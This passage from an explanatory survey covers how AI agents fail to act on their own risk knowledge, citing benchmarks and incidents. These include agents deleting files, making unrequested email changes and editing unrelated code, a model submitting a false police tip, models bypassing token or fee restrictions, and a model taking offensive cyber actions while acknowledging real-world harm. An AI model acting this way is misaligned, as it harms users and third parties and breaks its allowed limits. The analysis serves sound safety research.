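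These checks find omissions that get in the way of the goal, but a missing side effect usually doesn't. Suppose the model writes a delete list $\mathrm{Del}'(a)$ that leaves out some of the facts in the correct list $\mathrm{Del}(a)$, and that preconditions and goals only ever require facts to be true. If the planner's state $s'$ contains everything in the correct state $s$, the same holds after the next action:

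$$(s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a) \subseteq (s' \setminus \mathrm{Del}'(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

When a model's description of an action doesn't delete a fact that the action makes false, every plan that works under the correct description also works under the faulty one. If pushing a table breaks the vase and the description leaves "the vase is whole" in place, no goal becomes harder to reach, so a check for unreachable goals will never flag the mistake.

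*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* describes another way false facts can remain after an action. A language model created two predicates, "tile-clear" and "tile-free", with the same meaning. If an action deletes only one of them, the planner will treat the tile as both occupied and free. The system looks for such duplicates and sends them back for correction.

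A language model that writes a planner's file can therefore still omit effects that it can predict. If asked directly, the model might well predict that a cup will fall off a pushed table, but if the file doesn't mention the fall, the planner will predict that the cup stays where it is. A programmer could first ask the model what might go wrong with each action and have it add a predicate for each answer. The file would then probably include the cup's fall, but the planner would still have only what the model wrote down on that occasion.

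## Whether agents use what they know when they act

A classical planner can use only the effects that someone has listed for it. An *agent* built on a language model reads the task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, and at every step it can use whatever the model has learned about cups and tables. But its instructions usually describe the task and leave out what might break along the way. A model that would identify the danger if asked may still choose an action without considering it, or may consider it and take the action anyway.

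### The same model, asked and acting

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine models both ways. They first ran agents on 144 tasks with simulated tools and kept 328 distinct transcripts in which an agent had done something risky. In one case, much like the task Weld and Etzioni gave their software agent, the user has a nearly full disk and wants help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Each transcript became three tests:

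1. **Knowledge:** The model reads a short summary of the situation and the action, and answers whether the action is risky.
2. **Identification:** The model reads the full transcript, with its commands and outputs, and answers the same question.
3. **Execution:** The model receives the transcript up to the point just before the risky action, and continues the task itself. Another language model scores the safety of what it does from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counts as a pass.

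The pass rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7 | 88.4 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 81.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8 | 78.4 | 4.9 |
| Average of all nine | 99.3 | 78.2 | 13.3 |

The design exaggerates the gap between knowledge and action in two ways. All 328 cases come from transcripts in which some agent had already acted riskily, so 13 percent isn't an estimate of how often agents act safely in ordinary work. Because every case is risky, a model that always answered "yes" would also score 100 percent on the two question tests. Still, the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply that in at least 70 percent of cases it called the transcript risky but then got less than full marks for safety when it acted in the same situation.

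The models could name the risk when asked, so these effects were not unlisted. The test can't distinguish between the other two failures. A model that deletes the files may not have considered that they could be valuable, which would make their loss an underived effect. Or it may have considered this and still prioritized disk space, which would make the loss unweighted.

Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and the gap between identifying risks and avoiding them. They suspect that developers do most of their safety training in conversations, so what the models learn carries over poorly to work with tools. But the models they tested are now old. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of safety results from the AI company Anthropic, describes coding tests in which the start of the model's response was already written. Claude Mythos Preview had a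 destructive-action rate of 18 to 25 percent in these tests, about half the 40 to 48 percent rate of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so the gap may be narrowing.

### A phone in the sink

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in simulated kitchens, with 11 models and six kinds of hazard. In one scenario, the agent's task is to wash a butter knife, and there is a phone in the sink. If the agent puts the knife in the sink and turns on the tap, it cleans the knife but soaks the phone. A safe agent takes the phone out first and still gets the knife clean.

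One copy of the model acts as a safety judge and reports any hazard in the scene. Another copy chooses the next action. Both know the goal and the actions so far, and both see the view from the robot's camera. In half of the conditions they also get a text description of the visible objects, so the agent can't overlook the phone merely because it is hard to make out in the picture. With that description, the success rates in percent were:

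| Model | Names the hazard when asked | Removes the hazard when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2 | 19.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0 | 7.0 |

In the property damage category, which covers water-sensitive objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 85.7 to 35.7 percent. The model was tested on only 100 scenes in all, and these percentages are consistent with 12 and 5 scenes out of 14. The scoring was also strict, since an agent passed only if it immediately chose the one prescribed action and labelled its purpose as removing a hazard.

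Some of the hazards, such as an unattended stove, existed before the agent acted, so they test whether it notices danger more than whether it foresees the side effects of its own actions.

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models put the task ahead of safety, but one of their experiments suggests that the agent often hadn't thought of the hazards. In support of their conclusion, Qwen 3 VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7 percent of steps without a hazard, so it could plan, and most of the models' wrong actions were steps towards the goal. This would fit models that noticed the hazards but gave them no weight. However, the agent had instructions to deal with hazards, and when the researchers passed the judge's answer to the acting copy of Qwen 3 VL 32B, its success with misused appliances rose from 0.7 to 71.1 percent. An agent that had foreseen the danger and dismissed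 it would have had less reason to change course, although a warning also shows that someone cares about the danger.

Across all six hazards, the judge named the hazard in 57.2 percent of cases, but the acting copy removed it in only 32.5 percent. So in roughly a quarter of cases or more, the agent had a correct warning and still didn't do what the test required. It either gave those hazards no weight or couldn't fix them.

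Other benchmarks differ on where agents mainly fail. *IS-Bench* (2025), which tests agents in simulated household tasks, attributes the main difficulty to perceiving and recognising risks. *CAPSafe* (2026) replaces perception with a rich description of the household. Strong models then detect unsafe actions accurately but still struggle to produce long plans that are both safe and successful. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 1,350 hazardous tasks that scores perception, planning and execution separately and also found that many agents perceive hazards without planning around them. The results are compatible. Gemini 2.5 Pro named only 52.5 percent of the kitchen hazards from the camera image alone, so the first obstacle was seeing them. When a description removes that obstacle, the remaining difficulty is using the information to plan.

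*SafeAgentBench* (2024) reported that better language models made better plans but gained little safety awareness. The figures for kitchens are more encouraging, since the strongest model was also the safest. But it still scored more than 30 points lower when acting than when asked.

### Safe instructions in unsafe rooms

Many safety tests for robots use instructions that are dangerous in themselves, so a model can recognise the danger without looking at the room. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) instead pairs a harmless instruction with a hazardous scene. In one case, someone asks the agent to turn on a switch. The switch powers a soldering iron that is resting on a wooden desk and could start a fire once it heats up. Nothing in the instruction prompts the agent to check what the switch is connected to.

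Let $I$ be the instruction, $K$ the agent's knowledge of the world and $O$ what it observes, and let $h$ be 1 if the information in brackets is enough to conclude that the action is unsafe. The soldering iron belongs to a class of cases in which

$$h(I,K)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad h(I,K,O)=1.$$

By this definition the agent has every premise it needs, as R1 did when it pulled out the wagon. If it flips the switch, the fire is an underived or an unweighted effect. But if its vision system fails to register the iron, the fire is more like an unlisted effect. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise points out that a planner can't enforce constraints against a hazard that perception missed.

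*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, found that models typically judged safety differently when given text than when given images or video, and had trouble staying within a particular robot's physical limits. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model in that test, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke at least 30 percent of the constraints when it had to combine physical reasoning, visual information and the robot's own limits. A model that exceeds a stated force limit may have misjudged the force or ignored the limit, and the violation rate doesn't distinguish the two.

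A newer benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* says it tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe commands from the model that moves the robot, and whether it reports impossible tasks or asks a person for help. The reasoning model also stops the robot when someone comes close and restarts it when the area is clear. This safeguard works without judging what else in the room matters, but it protects only people who come near.

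*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) lists safety, dexterity and reliability among the improvements in the model Google DeepMind released that November. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* reports that, according to the same announcement, the company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 percent of "jailbreaks", attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. This figure measures protection against deliberate misuse, so a robot could resist every jailbreak and still turn on the soldering iron for someone who meant no harm.

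### Changes nobody asked for

For software agents, researchers can compare every change with a list of permitted ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this in SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made and $A$ the set the user authorised, including a few bookkeeping changes, the unrequested changes are

$$W \setminus A.$$

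This test, unlike the classical goal test, treats every change outside $A$ as a violation. It would be too strict for a delivery robot, but it is workable in an office database, where the program logs each change and most tasks need only one or two.

The benchmark sets four kinds of trap. The last column gives the percentage of runs with an unrequested change, averaged over 11 models:

| Trap | Request | Unrequested change | Rate |
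|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwards one without asking which | 38.8 |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also comments on a linked internal ticket | 11.0 |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replies to an older or similar email | 7.8 |
| Cascade | Move a meeting to 11 o'clock | Sends new invitations to outside partners | 6.5 |

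Overall, the agents met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made unrequested changes in 15.2 percent. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent included an unrequested change. That figure includes the ambiguous tasks, which automatically count as successes because they have no goal conditions. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unrequested change.

The models differed much more in how often they made unrequested changes than in how often they met the goal. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1 percent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6 percent, but GPT-5.4 made unrequested changes in 7.5 percent and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. Agents also made such changes about twice as often when the records were connected, as in a recurring series of meetings or an email with a related ticket.

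An agent that comments on the internal ticket chose to write the comment, so its mistake was misjudging what the user wanted, not failing to predict a side effect. The agent may have overlooked that outside partners would get invitations, or it may have intended the invitations as a courtesy. SABENCH records what changed and who could see it, but not why the agent made the change or how much harm it did. Some of the benchmark's boundaries are debatable, although three independent annotators reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority agreed with SABENCH on 72 of them.

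In programming, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports higher rates, though each figure is the worst result among the agents it tested. On coding tasks, agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59 percent of cases. On file management tasks, they modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of cases, and on system tasks they left unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79 percent of runs. They rarely changed a function's signature, which other code relies on to call it.

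The same study found that agents tend to act before reading the parts of the code that their changes depend on. This brings back the problem of unlisted effects. A model may know a lot about programming from its training, but it can't predict that an edit will break a particular file if it has never seen that file's contents.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic notified them in October, and found it in their records, marked as spam and not forwarded to investigators.

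The model probably predicted that submitting the form would send a tip, since that is what such forms do. It should also have taken into account that a real tip can waste investigators' time and distress a victim's family. The published explanation doesn't establish whether the model thought of this. It may have treated the page as practice material and never considered who would read the form, or it may have considered them and submitted it anyway. The assignment made a submission more likely, because filling in the form is an obvious example task for a page built around one.

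Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour it found into four categories. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have, which fits the police tip. Another is bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. In such cases the model overrides a limit, but Anthropic's general statement doesn't establish that the tip was one of them.

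In an earlier case, the model recognised the danger. In September 2026, Anthropic examined incidents in which its models had acted against real systems while working on cybersecurity exercises. Researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, "despite acknowledging a greater possibility of real-world harm." It could foresee the harm but gave it too little weight, so reminding it of the consequences would only have repeated what it had already acknowledged.

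### What helps, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to consider risks. Tang and colleagues compared this with a *verifier*, a second call to the same model that criticises each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The verifier works from a general summary of the situation, because the models had been better at judging summaries than full transcripts. Averaged over the eight models they tried, the results were:

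| Agent | Passes the execution test | Helpfulness, from 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Told only to do the task | 14% | 0.72 |
| Also given safety instructions | 45% | 1.17 |
| With a verifier and summaries | 69% | 1.18 |

Longer reasoning made little difference without a prompt to think about safety. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, passed 15.6 percent of the time when told just to do the task. With safety instructions, it passed 69.2 percent of the time, more than any other model given the same instructions. Reasoning seems to help once a model is directed to consider the consequences of its actions.

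Improving safety did not reduce helpfulness here, and one round of criticism gave most of the benefit, though it required extra computation for every action. But all the test cases were risky, so a verifier that also objected to harmless actions would not have scored lower. Researchers who did measure task success often found that safety measures reduced it. In *IS-Bench*, reasoning about safety made agents safer but less likely to finish the task. In *CAPSafe*, demonstrations of safe plans helped consistently, while general safety guidelines helped only the proprietary models.

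*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested two remedies on 115 of its tasks with three models. Requiring the agent to ask for confirmation cut unrequested changes by 52 to 71 percent, but lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points. An agent that met 89 goals in 100 tasks and made unrequested changes in 15 would instead meet about 72 to 76 goals and make such changes in four to seven tasks. Previewing each change lowered the share of goals met by less, but significantly reduced unrequested changes for only one model, Qwen 3.5 Plus. A preview won't stop an agent from making a change it doesn't recognize as a problem, such as commenting on the ticket.

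A separate judge can raise false alarms. In the simulated kitchens, nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had placed none. Suppose a robot meets a real hazard in ten of every 1,000 steps, and its judge detects 92.5 percent of them but also objects to half of the safe steps. The judge would raise about nine correct alarms and 495 false ones. If the robot stopped for each, it would spend its time on things that don't matter, as R2D1 did. Warnings can also distract an agent from hazards it was handling well. With the judge, Qwen 3 VL 32B's success with fire hazards fell from 71.2 to 43.7 percent.

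Using a small model to check for hazards at least reduces the computation needed. *EMBGuard* (2026) trained models of two and four billion parameters to spot and explain household hazards, and reports that they performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This matters for a robot that must decide quickly, as R1D1 failed to do, because ASIMOV-2.0 found that small models and models with less time to compute usually judged safety worse. A robot can also ask a person when it is unsure, but *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* points out that the value of asking depends on how long the answer takes and how much of the person's attention it uses. The owner of a dishwashing robot will probably welcome a question about a phone in the sink, but would be less happy to be asked about every spoon.
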